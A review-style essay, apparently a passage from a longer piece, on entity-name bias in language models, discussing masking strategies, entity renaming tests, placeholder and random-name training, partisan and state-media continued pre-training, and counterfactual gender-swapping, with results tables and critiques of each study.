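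Entity knowledge is also broader than entity-name bias, because it includes knowing who Jack Higgins is when the passage really is about him. Bias would do its harm in passages like the one about a novelist called Barack Obama. Comparing the second and third rows of the table is one way to look for that harm, because names that are answers to trivia questions are presumably better known than random combinations from US name lists. All three models did better with the better-known names, the opposite of what a strong bias would produce. The comparison isn't clean, though, since the models may have learned during fine-tuning that certain names tend to be answers, and that advantage could hide some harm.

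An average could also hide poor results on a few names. Yan and colleagues tried ten replacements per question and counted how often a model was right with all ten. On TriviaQA, SpanBERT was right with all ten for 51.1% of questions when the names came from the same test and 49.6% when they came from the US lists, so changing the name often changed whether the answer was right. Again, the better-known names were no more of a problem than the ordinary ones.

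### 8,000 more steps

Yan and colleagues then tried to improve SpanBERT, the most robust of the three models, with 8,000 more steps of pre-training. Each step used 2,048 sequences of 256 tokens, for about 4.2 billion tokens in total. They reused SpanBERT's original pre-training text, a mixture of books and English Wikipedia, so that new subject matter couldn't explain any improvement. Because the text was the same, the experiment can't test the 2020 study's claim about different corpora.

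What they varied was the rule for choosing which 15% of the tokens to hide:

- ordinary masking hides single tokens at random, as BERT's pre-training did;
- whole-word masking hides every token of a chosen word;
- span masking hides runs of neighbouring words, as SpanBERT's pre-training did;
- entity masking hides a whole name half of the time and uses span masking the other half.

They fine-tuned each of the four resulting models for question answering in the usual way, so any gain they measured had survived that step.

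The masking rule determines what the model learns. If the rule hides only "Trump" in "Donald Trump", the model can most easily fill the gap by learning that Trump follows Donald, which strengthens grounding. Hiding both words forces the model to use the rest of the sentence, but this also trains it to connect facts with famous names. For example, if the sentence mentions the 45th president of the United States, the model must link that description to Donald Trump to fill the gap.

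The published paper reports results for these models when the software renamed places and organisations as well as people, so the scores are not comparable with those of 2021. Two of the clearer ones are:

| Test | No extra training | Ordinary masking | Entity masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, names from public lists | 57.9 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| TriviaQA, random strings | 51.9 | 48.1 | 55.5 |

SearchQA is another dataset that pairs questions with web text automatically. The two models with extra training read the same text for the same number of steps, but their scores on the random strings differed by 7.4 points. More training alone was therefore not enough, and with ordinary masking it did harm. Ordinary masking is BERT's old rule, so my best guess is that 8,000 steps of it undid part of what had made SpanBERT better than BERT.

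The gains were modest. Several of them were not statistically significant, and scores on SQuAD fell slightly.

The published results for these models omit the condition where names are replaced with others from the same test, so they can't show whether the extra training reduced reliance on entity knowledge. The 2021 version includes that condition for people's names in TriviaQA. The last two columns are differences between scores. The first shows how much entity knowledge helps, and the second shows how much further performance drops when the replacement is a random string.

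| Extra training | Original names | Names from the same test | Random strings | Knowledge | Strangeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.63 | 72.44 | 56.97 | 7.19 | 15.47 |
| Ordinary masking | 79.32 | 73.00 | 53.16 | 6.32 | 19.84 |
| Whole-word masking | 79.56 | 72.80 | 55.84 | 6.76 | 16.96 |
| Span masking | 80.19 | 72.93 | 61.41 | 7.26 | 11.52 |
| Entity masking | 80.83 | 73.88 | 61.20 | 6.95 | 12.68 |

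Entity masking reduced the value of entity knowledge by a quarter of a point, which is well within the noise, since SpanBERT's scores in the first two columns had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points over three fine-tuning runs. The drop in score from a strange name shrank by almost 3 points with entity masking and by almost 4 with span masking, which doesn't single out names. The improvement therefore seems to come from hiding several neighbouring words at once. These differences are also uncertain, because the random-string score varied by 2.7 points between runs.

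The extra training might help a model process text about someone with a very unusual name. "Donald" has the opposite problem, since it appears too often with one surname in the training data. Yan and colleagues also replaced full names with other full names, and didn't measure what the model predicts after a first name alone.

### Renaming tests on later models

Most later studies rename entities without retraining the model. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names of people, places, nationalities and organisations into a newer version of SQuAD, in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Exact match fell by 3.9 points for the large version of DeBERTa, 3.5 for RoBERTa and 1.5 for BERT. BERT's overall drop was small because its score fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on answerable questions but rose from 82.3 to 87.1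 on unanswerable ones. The unfamiliar names apparently made it more likely to find no answer. Some of the errors may come from the renaming software, which swapped people's names correctly in only 89% of a checked sample.

Replacing entities can lower scores far more on other tasks. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced entities in a test of whether models could identify the relation between two entities in a text, and found that F1 scores fell by 30% to 50%.

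Current models lose much less accuracy, but they still lose some. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction, with invented people, places and companies and different numbers and dates. The best of the nine models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% correct to 92.3%, a 78% increase in errors. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the entities, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

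Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to those reasoning questions matched the answer for the original article, so the models seldom erred by falling back on the real facts. Wang and Song similarly found that current models didn't answer with a celebrity's real details when a text contradicted them. Familiar material evidently makes reading easier in some other way. Tighidet and colleagues also changed numbers and dates, so we can't attribute the whole effect to names.

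Their most relevant result for entity-name bias comes from changing only some of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The models were less accurate on half-changed articles, which put familiar names alongside invented facts, than on completely invented ones.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. A version of the small open model OLMo 3 that reasons step by step scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on the real articles but only 12.6 points higher on the fictitious ones, so the gap between them grew.

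### Replacing names with placeholders

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names throughout the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder whenever a name recurred in a document. Unlike entity masking, this training never requires the model to predict the real name. They trained some models on this text from the start, and in one experiment they used it to continue pre-training a model already trained on ordinary text.

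The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning. The recall questions come without a passage, so the model has to answer them from memory.

| Training text | Recall | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.1 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary, then placeholders | 28.5 | 58.9 |
| Placeholders from the start | 2.9 | 60.8 |

Continued pre-training achieved almost two thirds of the improvement on common-sense questions, but less than a fifth of the reduction in recall. The model changed how it answered questions but kept most of the facts it had learned about named people and things. Cohen and colleagues report a similar pattern for questions that come with a passage, although their average doesn't match the scores they give for each test.

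Even the small drop in recall may have little to do with names. A model trained from the start with random tokens hidden, at the same rate as the placeholders, had a recall of 28.7%, almost the same as after continued pre-training. Damaging the text in any way might have had this effect. Continuing the original model's training with random tokens hidden would show whether the placeholders had any additional effect on recall.

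Placeholders will probably work badly if they are introduced late in training. If the new text hardly ever contains the word "Donald", training hardly ever corrects what the model predicts after it, so the old link can survive. Starting early makes a big difference, but replacing only some names still leaves substantial recall. When Cohen and colleagues used placeholders from the start of training for half of the names they had detected, recall was still 20.9%, and with three quarters replaced it was 9.0%.

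They also tried replacing names with random others of the same type. On questions with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, this raised the score from 35.7 to 38.1, compared with 44.9 for placeholders. These questions test reading, so the scores don't show whether the model's associations with names became weaker. Exchanging whole names would mix up the facts around Donald Trump, but "Trump" would still follow "Donald", so it wouldn't reduce grounding much either. All of these models were small. The ones in the table had 1.7 billion parameters and learned from only 2.5 billion tokens, far less than current chatbots.

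Names can also be hidden only when a model is in use, which requires no retraining. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek models relied more on the dialogue they were given when placeholders replaced the entities in it. However, some questions can't be answered without the names. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, with a placeholder in place of "Europe". A CV loses much less information without the applicant's name, so hiding names may be a safer choice for screening applicants than any of the retraining tried here.

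## Retraining GPT-2 on partisan tweets about politicians

Yan and colleagues gave their model more of the text it had already learned from. Training on new text can go further and change which words a model predicts after a famous name. In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on millions of tweets by Democrats and another on millions of tweets by Republicans. Given the prompt "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" for the Democratic copy (10.36%) and "liar" for the Republican copy (2.96%).

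A single model trained on both sets of tweets no longer gave different answers for the two parties. They suggest that the opposing feelings neutralised each other. If so, training on balanced text could remove bias from a name, but the result has a simpler explanation.

### Two copies of GPT-2

Jiang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for ten epochs on 4,759,441 tweets from each party, written between January 2019 and April 2020. They included only users who followed politicians from a single party, and assigned each user to that party. I count this here as continued pre-training because the models learned to predict the next word of raw tweets, though the paper calls it fine-tuning.

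They then prompted the models with 30 names, 16 of people (such as Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and Anthony Fauci) and 14 of groups (such as feminists and big business). Each model generated 1,000 responses per name. A sentiment classifier scored each response −1, 0 or 1, and they used the average as a measure of the model's attitude toward that name.

The models' attitudes were checked against a survey by the American National Election Studies (ANES), in which 3,080 adults rated the same names from 0 to 100 in April 2020. Democrats gave Trump 17.66 on average and Republicans gave him 77.83, so the Republican model should be warmer about Trump. Accuracy is the share of the 30 names for which the models and the survey agree on which party is warmer. Always answering "the Democrats" would score 70%, because Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the names.

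| Model | "X" | "X is/are" | "X is/are a" | "X is/are the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2, told which party to speak for | 74.00 | 72.00 | 75.33 | 77.33 |
| Two partisan models, starting from GPT-2 | 84.67 | 96.00 | 91.33 | 97.33 |
| Two partisan models, trained from scratch | 90.00 | 90.00 | 86.00 | 90.67 |
| One model on both parties' tweets, starting from GPT-2 | 53.33 | 50.67 | 52.67 | 38.00 |
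| One model on both parties' tweets, from scratch | 48.67 | 50.67 | 47.33 | 55.33 |

With the best prompt, the partisan models were wrong only on "White people", whom the two parties rated almost alike. Both models began as the same GPT-2, so any real difference between them means the tweets changed at least one. But the change could be small, because with 1,000 responses per name, a gap of a tenth of a point between the two averages would nearly always be enough to determine which is higher.

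It didn't take much text either. Marco Rubio's surname turned up about 500 times in each party's tweets, and the models still got Rubio right. (With ten passes over the data, that makes about 5,000 encounters for each model.)

How much the models learned beyond the tweets themselves is less clear. Jiang and colleagues also tried a plain search, averaging the sentiment of all the tweets that contained a surname or group name. This got 28 of the 30 right, including every one of the 16 people. When they checked the completions of "X is/are the", they found that 64.93% of the Republican model's and 69.56% of the Democratic model's were already in the training data. They recommend fewer epochs and a move away from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word. (Greedy decoding would produce the same response 1,000 times, and elsewhere the paper describes random sampling, so it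 is hard to say how much the decoding was to blame.)

Much of the measured attitude may therefore come from the models reproducing tweets they were trained on. A model that reproduces hostile tweets about a politician might also give a lower rating to a job applicant with the same name, but the experiment gives no evidence of that. The researchers did not train the models again afterwards, so it is unknown whether the new attitudes would have lasted through further training.

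### What the old training still contributed

Training that started from GPT-2 scored 6.66 points higher on the best prompt than training from scratch, a difference of two names out of 30. Jiang and colleagues think pre-training had given GPT-2 general knowledge about the people and groups. If they are right, that knowledge survived ten passes over partisan tweets, and a developer trying to overwrite what a model has learned about a famous person should expect some of it to survive too.

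The evidence for this is thin. On the prompt with the name alone, the models trained from scratch scored higher, 90.00% to 84.67%. That prompt is poor because it often produced fragments, such as a name followed by question marks, but the advantage also depends on the sentiment classifier. When Jiang and colleagues rescored the outputs with VADER, which relies on a word list, both kinds of model scored 93.33% on the longest prompt.

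Even where starting from GPT-2 gives a real advantage, the cause could be GPT-2's better English as well as its knowledge of people. The models trained from scratch had to learn English from about 100 million words of tweets, and clumsier sentences are harder to score. Comparing names that are frequent in the tweets with names that are rare would help separate the two explanations. If GPT-2's prior knowledge of people matters, starting from GPT-2 should help most with the rare names.

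### Both parties' tweets in one model

The model trained on the pooled tweets is the closest in this experiment to one retrained on balanced text. Because there was only one model, the researchers had to specify the party in the prompt by putting "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think" before each name. Accuracy fell to between 38.00% and 55.33%, below the 70% for always answering "the Democrats". The researchers conjecture that combining the tweets neutralised the sentiment the model was supposed to learn.

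But the test can't detect neutral sentiment, because it only checks which of the two openings produces more positive responses. Suppose the pooled model's responses about Trump were strongly negative whichever opening it was given. Both averages might then be −0.6, tiny random differences would decide which was higher, and the model would be right about half the time. The same would happen if its responses were all strongly positive or all neutral. Seven of the eight pooled results lie between 47% and 56%, as expected from chance. The eighth, 38.00%, is low even for chance, so the opening may have had a slight effect in the wrong direction on that prompt.

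The model probably did ignore the opening, because the tweets carried no party labels, so nothing in training taught it that "As a Republican, I think" should be followed by the kind of thing Republicans tweet. GPT-2 was bad at this from the start, scoring at most 77.33%. In *Reading Between the Tweets*, He, Rao and colleagues (2024) saw a similar failure when they told the original GPT-2 to speak as an independent who agrees with each party a certain percentage of the time, and the attitudes it expressed barely followed the percentages.

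GPT-3 Curie, a larger OpenAI model that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, scored 93.33% on its best prompt with the same openings and no retraining. Its training text presumably included plenty of opinions from both parties, but these hadn't cancelled out, and the model could produce either party's view when prompted.

A model trained on a mixture of texts should reproduce that mixture. If the two parties' tweets about Fauci counted equally, the pooled model would follow "Dr. Fauci is a" with "hero" about 6% of the time and "liar" about 2%. The responses might average near zero, but hardly any would be neutral. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports something comparable for facts. As the share of false statements in the continued pre-training text rose, models moved from the true answer to the false one, while the proportion of ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25–35%.

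The pooled tweets also weren't balanced for each politician. Each party supplied the same number of tweets, but Obama's name appears 33,105 times in the Republican tweets and 15,390 times in the Democratic ones, so about two-thirds of his mentions come from Republicans. Elizabeth Warren's surname appears 6,969 times in the Republican tweets and 18,954 times in the Democratic ones.

He, Rao and colleagues come closer to testing what a mixture does. They continued training GPT-2 separately on tweets from 20 online communities, in which between 5% and 96% of the tweets were liberal, and used the same 30 names. The attitude they expected for each community was

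expected rating = (liberal share × liberals' ANES rating) + (conservative share × conservatives' ANES rating).

For any one name, this ranks the communities by their liberal share, or in the reverse order. The models' attitudes followed that order with a rank correlation of about 0.40 to 0.45, so the mix of opinions in the corpus mattered. Within a single community, however, the models' ranking of the 30 names correlated with the expected ranking at no more than 0.16. The models were much better at ranking communities by how much they liked Trump than at showing how much any one community liked him. Most of the communities were also heavily liberal, and the few near an even split were small, so the study provides little evidence about what a balanced corpus would do.

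Labelling each training tweet by side may be enough for one model to keep the two sides' attitudes separate. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on the CommunityLM tweets, with an instruction before each tweet that asked for a liberal or a conservative perspective. Fine-tuning brought the model's answers closer to each side's real balance of support and opposition on nearly every pandemic topic, but mostly made them less accurate on abortion. Because the test covered issues rather than politicians, and the model was much larger than GPT-2, the result only makes it plausible that the pooled GPT-2 had learned both attitudes but had no signal for which one to express.

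To find out whether the sentiment had become neutral, Jiang and colleagues could have compared the average for each name before and after training, without any party in the prompt. A measure from Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, would be better still. They put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences and had models label the sentiment towards the person named. The labels should not depend on the name, so they computed

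inconsistency = average over sentences of H(labels across all names),

where H is entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label. All seven models they tested, in all six languages, scored above zero. Invented names lowered the inconsistency without ending it, so some of it comes from who the politicians are and some from names in general. The same comparison, run before and after training on balanced text, would show how much of the first part had gone.

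### Full names and first names

The CommunityLM test refers to every person by full name, so its results show attitudes toward the politicians themselves, not toward other people with the same first names. Training on balanced opinions about Donald Trump wouldn't do much to reduce a model's bias about other people named Donald, because all of those tweets would still be about Trump.

Tweets may be poor material for weakening the link between "Donald" and "Trump". "Trump" appears 338,759 times in the two sets together, but "Donald Trump" only 13,980 times, about 4% as often, so most of the training on Trump did not affect what the model predicts after "Donald". For Bernie Sanders, training may instead have weakened the prediction of the surname. Name-recognition software run on the same tweets by He, Guo and colleagues found "Bernie", apparently without the surname, among the ten most frequent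 names. A model trained on such tweets would learn to write about Sanders after "Bernie" without writing "Sanders" next. The surname test of Shwartz and colleagues would then show weaker grounding even though grounding had grown stronger. Their other test, based on the sentiment and wording of texts that begin "Bernie is a", would be more likely to detect the increase.

### From opinions to decisions

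The attitudes a model learns from a corpus can also affect how it performs later tasks. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pre-training RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six corpora of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, three from news sites and three from Reddit. They then had each model respond to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives separate scores from −10 to 10 for social and economic questions.

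Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on social questions after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points with Reddit text and 0.64 with news. Training for longer, or on more text, did not push the scores to the extremes. Feng and colleagues take the small shifts as a sign that a model's original leaning is hard to alter. The shifts may also be small because training makes a model resemble its corpus, and most partisan news is not extreme.

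They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and four partisan versions of it to detect hate speech and misinformation, which CommunityLM did not attempt. Overall scores stayed close. The version trained on right-wing Reddit had the largest drop on misinformation, where accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 88.80% to 86.01%. The models differed more in which statements they misclassified. Right-leaning models failed to flag a false statement by Trump about crime, while left-leaning models failed to flag a misleading one by Sanders about water bills. The original RoBERTa flagged both.

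Crime and water bills are partisan subjects in themselves, so the names may not have affected the decisions. Putting Sanders's name on Trump's statement would have shown whether they did. The researchers also left the two centrist corpora out of this part of the experiment, so there is no evidence on whether moderate text would have made the decisions fairer.

### Chinese state media and newer models

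A 2026 study with a larger model is the best recent evidence that new text can change attitudes to political leaders. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued pre-training Llama 2, in its version with 13 billion parameters, on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects;
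- ordinary web pages.

The researchers paused training at intervals, fine-tuned each saved version on the same English instructions, and asked it in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same instructions but without the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other articles and the web pages also raised the rate, though by less, so part of the effect came from training on more Chinese text of any kind rather than from the script.

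The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, and it combines questions about leaders with questions about institutions. Still, the change survived instruction tuning, which CommunityLM's models never went through. It was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, and weaker in English. A corrective corpus in one language might therefore leave bias about a name largely unchanged in other languages. Waight and colleagues point out that the model had seen the new text last, which probably exaggerated its influence. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged. They did not try to reverse the effect with opposing text.

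The same study shows how lopsided text about a leader can be. In a large public collection of web pages, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Of the Chinese documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% did.

Instruction tuning can also shape a model's attitudes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three families of models before and after instruction tuning and attributes their partisan leanings mainly to the tuning. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) uses seven pairs of models to reach a similar conclusion about attitudes to countries. The corpus could still matter at that stage, because instruction tuning also uses text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning political documents outnumbered right-leaning ones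 by about two to one in the OLMo models' pre-training data and by 6.29 to one in one of the instruction sets. None of the three papers isolates attitudes to named people, but a developer who balanced only the pre-training text could easily reintroduce a slant during instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning can also hide an attitude. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Donald Trump's presidency was". The version without instruction tuning continued with "a disaster for the environment", while the tuned version listed events and controversies. Tam still found a partisan direction in the tuned model's internal states, so a neutral answer about Trump is weak evidence that the attitude has gone.

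## Continued pre-training on gender-balanced text

Researchers can balance a corpus by gender more easily than by opinions about a politician, because they can write the missing sentences themselves. Counterfactual data augmentation copies each training sentence that mentions a man or a woman, swaps the gendered words in the copy, and keeps both versions. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training BERT on a few thousand such pairs, which almost eliminated its preference for "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations. Only part of this method applies to names like Donald, because a famous person has no counterpart to swap in.

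### How to swap a name

One training sentence is "The manager was taken aback by her directness", and its copy has "his" instead of "her". A model trained on both best predicts the missing pronoun by giving "his" and "her" the same probability, whatever it had learned about managers before.

Names complicate gender swapping because a program that changes only pronouns and titles turns "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, avoided this by leaving a gendered word unchanged if it referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues point out in *It's All in the Name* (2019) that this can make the bias worse. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the added copy does too, so the corpus links "he" with "executive" twice.

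They also swapped names, using 2,500 pairs of common male and female names. The names in each pair had to be similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender. If Taylor were paired with John, male Taylors would become Johns and the text would still be about men. If the very common James were paired with the rare Sybil, most Sybils in the new corpus would appear in contexts typical of men, so the name would come to indicate those contexts.

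Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this on word embeddings, an older technology than BERT that represents words as lists of numbers. They trained the embeddings from scratch. The most strongly gendered words clustered by gender much less than before, but a classifier trained on some of those words could still identify the original gender association of the others, with 88.9% accuracy for embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

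Swapping names can also make a sentence false. In one of Hossain and colleagues' sentences, a man points to "his treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner", and in the copy a woman points to "her treasury secretary, Cynthia Geithner". Timothy Geithner was Barack Obama's treasury secretary, but no Cynthia Geithner has held that post. The researchers then repeated the sentence with their other pairs of names, producing treasury secretaries called Michael Geithner, Jennifer Geithner and others. These errors may not matter much if the only aim is to separate gender from occupation, but a model trained on many such sentences could become less reliable about real people. The researchers didn't test for that.

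### Training BERT on balanced news

Hossain and colleagues measured bias in seven models and retrained three of them: BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. All three date from 2018 or 2019. They didn't retrain the other four, which were versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT, because those models split some of the occupation words and names into several tokens.

They took English news sentences from two machine translation collections and kept those that contained both one of 60 occupations and a gendered word. They made three training sets, one for "he" and "she", one for "his" and "her", and one for first names, each with between 6,200 and 6,900 sentences including the copies. They trained a separate copy of each model on each set for 200 passes. Gururangan and colleagues, by contrast, used billions of tokens per corpus.

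The set with first names has little variety for its size. Few news sentences contained both an occupation and one of the 58 common names on the researchers' list, so they repeated each of these sentences with all 58 names. This produced 18,676 sentences, which is exactly 322 × 58, so there were probably only 322 originals. They used about a third of the 18,676 for training.

To measure bias, they wrote 51 template sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer", put each of the 60 occupations into each template, and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. They call their score MALoR, for "mean absolute log of ratio":

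MALoR = (1/M) Σ over occupations | (1/N) Σ over templates log₂( P(he) / P(she) ) |

Here M is 60 and N is 51. The logarithm is positive when the model gives "he" the higher probability, negative when it gives "she" the higher probability, and zero when the two are equal. The formula averages the logarithms over the templates for each occupation, takes the absolute value so that a bias toward "he" for engineers can't cancel out a bias toward "she" for nurses, and then averages over the occupations. A score of 1 means that the model typically gives one pronoun twice the probability of the other.

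| Gendered words | BERT-base before | BERT-base after | BERT-large before | BERT-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | 1.27 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| his, her | 2.51 | 0.36 | 2.55 | 0.47 |
| First names | 1.37 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

The scores after training are averages over five runs. In BERT-base, the typical ratio between "he" and "she" fell from about 2.4 to 1.06, and the ratio between "his" and "her" fell from 5.7 to 1.3. DistilBERT's scores also fell, to between 0.13 and 0.42. The models' preference for engineers after "he" and nurses after "she" shrank as well when the researchers gave them the gendered word and hid the occupation instead.

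MALoR can miss some kinds of bias. If "he" is more probable for nurses in half of the templates and "she" in the other half, the differences cancel out and nurses score zero. For first names, the formula compares the average probability of 29 male names with that of 29 female names, so a good score doesn't rule out odd behaviour with individual names. The researchers report each score only for the model trained on the matching set, so it is unclear whether training on "he" and "she" had any effect on "his" and "her".

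A more important limit is that the training sentences were selected because they contained the same 60 occupations that the test uses, and the paper reports no test on occupations held back from training. Two of the ten occupations in its charts, programmer and chef, are missing from its printed list, which has only 54 entries. They were probably left off the list by mistake rather than held back from training, because the paper describes the ten as a random selection from the 60. The test templates differ from the news sentences used in training, so what the models learned did carry over to new wording. Training on 40 occupations and testing on the other 20 would show whether it also carries over to new occupations.

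Hossain and colleagues checked whether the training had damaged the models by fine-tuning them to label film reviews as positive or negative. BERT-base had an accuracy of 92.3% without the balanced text and between 92.1% and 92.4% with it. BERT-large went from 92.6% to between 92.4% and 93.2%. DistilBERT's accuracy stayed close to its original 90.5% in two of the three experiments, and the 98.1% reported for the third is probably a misprint. This task doesn't test whether the models make fairer decisions about people.

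### Swapping early and swapping late

Hossain and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same news sentences without the swaps, so they couldn't separate the effect of gender balance from that of the extra training. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, but with models trained from scratch. They used a small model similar to BERT and the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Training one takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so they could train a new model each time they changed the corpus.

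Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term enlarged the corpus by about 59%. A comparison corpus had the same number of added sentences, but these were unchanged copies of random ones. The bias score was the share of test items in which a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, where 50% is neutral. The swapped copies clearly reduced the bias, while the random copies reduced it only slightly, so most of the benefit came from balancing the text rather than repeating it. The result for the swapped copies held up in repeated runs with different random seeds. Both kinds of copies slowed the model's learning at first.

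Trhlik and colleagues also took pre-trained BERT and two pre-trained BabyLM models and trained them further on 10 million words of Wikipedia, with swapped copies of the sentences that contained gendered or racial terms. The bias fell in all three models, more with gender swaps than with racial ones, but the models also lost some general ability.

In another run, the models were trained further on the same Wikipedia text with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. This reduced the bias less than the swaps did. The run is only a rough control for extra training, because dropout can itself disrupt biased associations. The early and late experiments also used different corpora, so it is hard to tell how much a developer loses by starting late. A developer whose existing model has a bias about Donald has to start late or train a new model.

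### What to swap in for a famous name

Gender swaps work well because the target is an even split, and every swapped copy supplies the missing example. Donald Trump's name has no counterpart of this kind, and replacing his full name in the copies would still leave "Trump" after "Donald" in all the originals.

The nearest equivalent to a swapped copy is a sentence about an ordinary person with only the first name changed. For example, "Kenneth Miller, who runs a bakery" becomes "Donald Miller, who runs a bakery". This avoids altering sentences about Trump or inventing facts about him. The copies need many different surnames and backgrounds, because otherwise the model could come to associate "Donald" mainly with the few Donalds in them.

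There is also much further to go than with pronouns. A score like MALoR for grounding could compare the probability of the famous surname with that surname's real share among people called Donald:

log₂( P(Trump after "my best friend, Donald") / share of Donalds named Trump )

GPT2-XL gave "Trump" a probability of 34.1% in that sentence. If one Donald in 10,000 has the surname Trump, the model overestimates the surname's probability by a factor of about 3,400, which gives a score of log₂(0.341 / 0.0001), or about 11.7. BERT-base started with a factor of 2.4 for "he" and "she", so its near-perfect result is weak evidence that a similar amount of text would remove a link as strong as Donald's. The score would also understate the improvement, since retraining that brought "Trump" down to 1% would remove most of the practical problem and still leave a score of 6.6.

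The lack of a test on unseen occupations matters even more for names. A model might learn from balanced text that pronouns are unpredictable in general, which would help with every occupation. It is less clear that sentences about ordinary people named Donald would teach it anything about Hillary or Bernie. If they didn't, a developer would have to identify every affected famous name and find new text for each. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with first names can't settle this, because their list didn't include Donald, Hillary or Bernie.

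### Random names in training text

Another approach is to replace all personal names with random ones. This doesn't require a list of problem cases and, unlike the placeholders that Cohen and colleagues used, keeps names in the text. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) warns that gender associations that come with names can persist when a model trained on anonymised text is used on real-world text, which isn't anonymised.

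In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) measured how fine-tuning with random names affected bias in BlenderBot, a chatbot from 2020. They had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other after one introduced itself by name. Then they replaced the name in each introduction with a random one and fine-tuned the chatbot on these conversations. They measured bias with a classifier that guessed from each line of conversation whether the name was a man's or a woman's. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% its accuracy was. In the last column, the chatbot introduced itself with an adjective and a gendered noun, such as "woman", instead of a name.

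| Fine-tuning | Introduced by name | Introduced without a name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 2.92 |
| Own conversations, original names | 1.10 | 2.47 |
| Own conversations, random names | 0.15 | 2.32 |

Randomising the names removed most of the bias that came from names but did little to reduce bias from the other introductions. Most of the small improvement there also appeared with the original names.

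These figures are about gender, but one of the chatbot's reactions looks like entity-name bias. It tended to answer "Hi! My name is Martha" with an odd reply in capital letters containing the words "that name". The reply probably comes from the 2016 film *Batman v Superman*, in which Batman hears the name Martha and shouts, "Why did you say that name?" Smith and Williams don't report whether random names stopped this reply.

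Two other studies put random names into a corpus for continued pre-training. Both used a large public collection of notes from a Boston hospital, in which tags such as "Known Last Name" replace the real names. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) gave each patient a random first name and surname, continued pre-training BERT on the notes, and then tried to extract what it had learned about the patients.

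One of their experiments comes close to testing grounding. They gave the model a patient's first name, hid the surname, and checked whether the model assigned the correct surname a higher probability for patients named in the notes than for patients who weren't. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 would mean these probabilities always separated the two groups.

| Training text | Score for surnames |
|---|---|
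| Notes with random names | 0.503 |
| The same notes, with the patient's name before every sentence | 0.517 |
| Only sentences that state a patient's full name and a condition | 0.733 |

The first result isn't surprising, because a patient's first name and surname appeared together in only about one sentence in 7,700. The second is more interesting, because BERT hardly learned which surname belonged to which first name even when the pairs were repeated constantly. This is mildly encouraging for a corrective corpus, since text about many different people named Donald probably wouldn't create another link as strong as the one between Donald and Trump. But Lehman and colleagues looked only for new links, and didn't check whether BERT's existing ones, such as that between Donald and Trump, had weakened.

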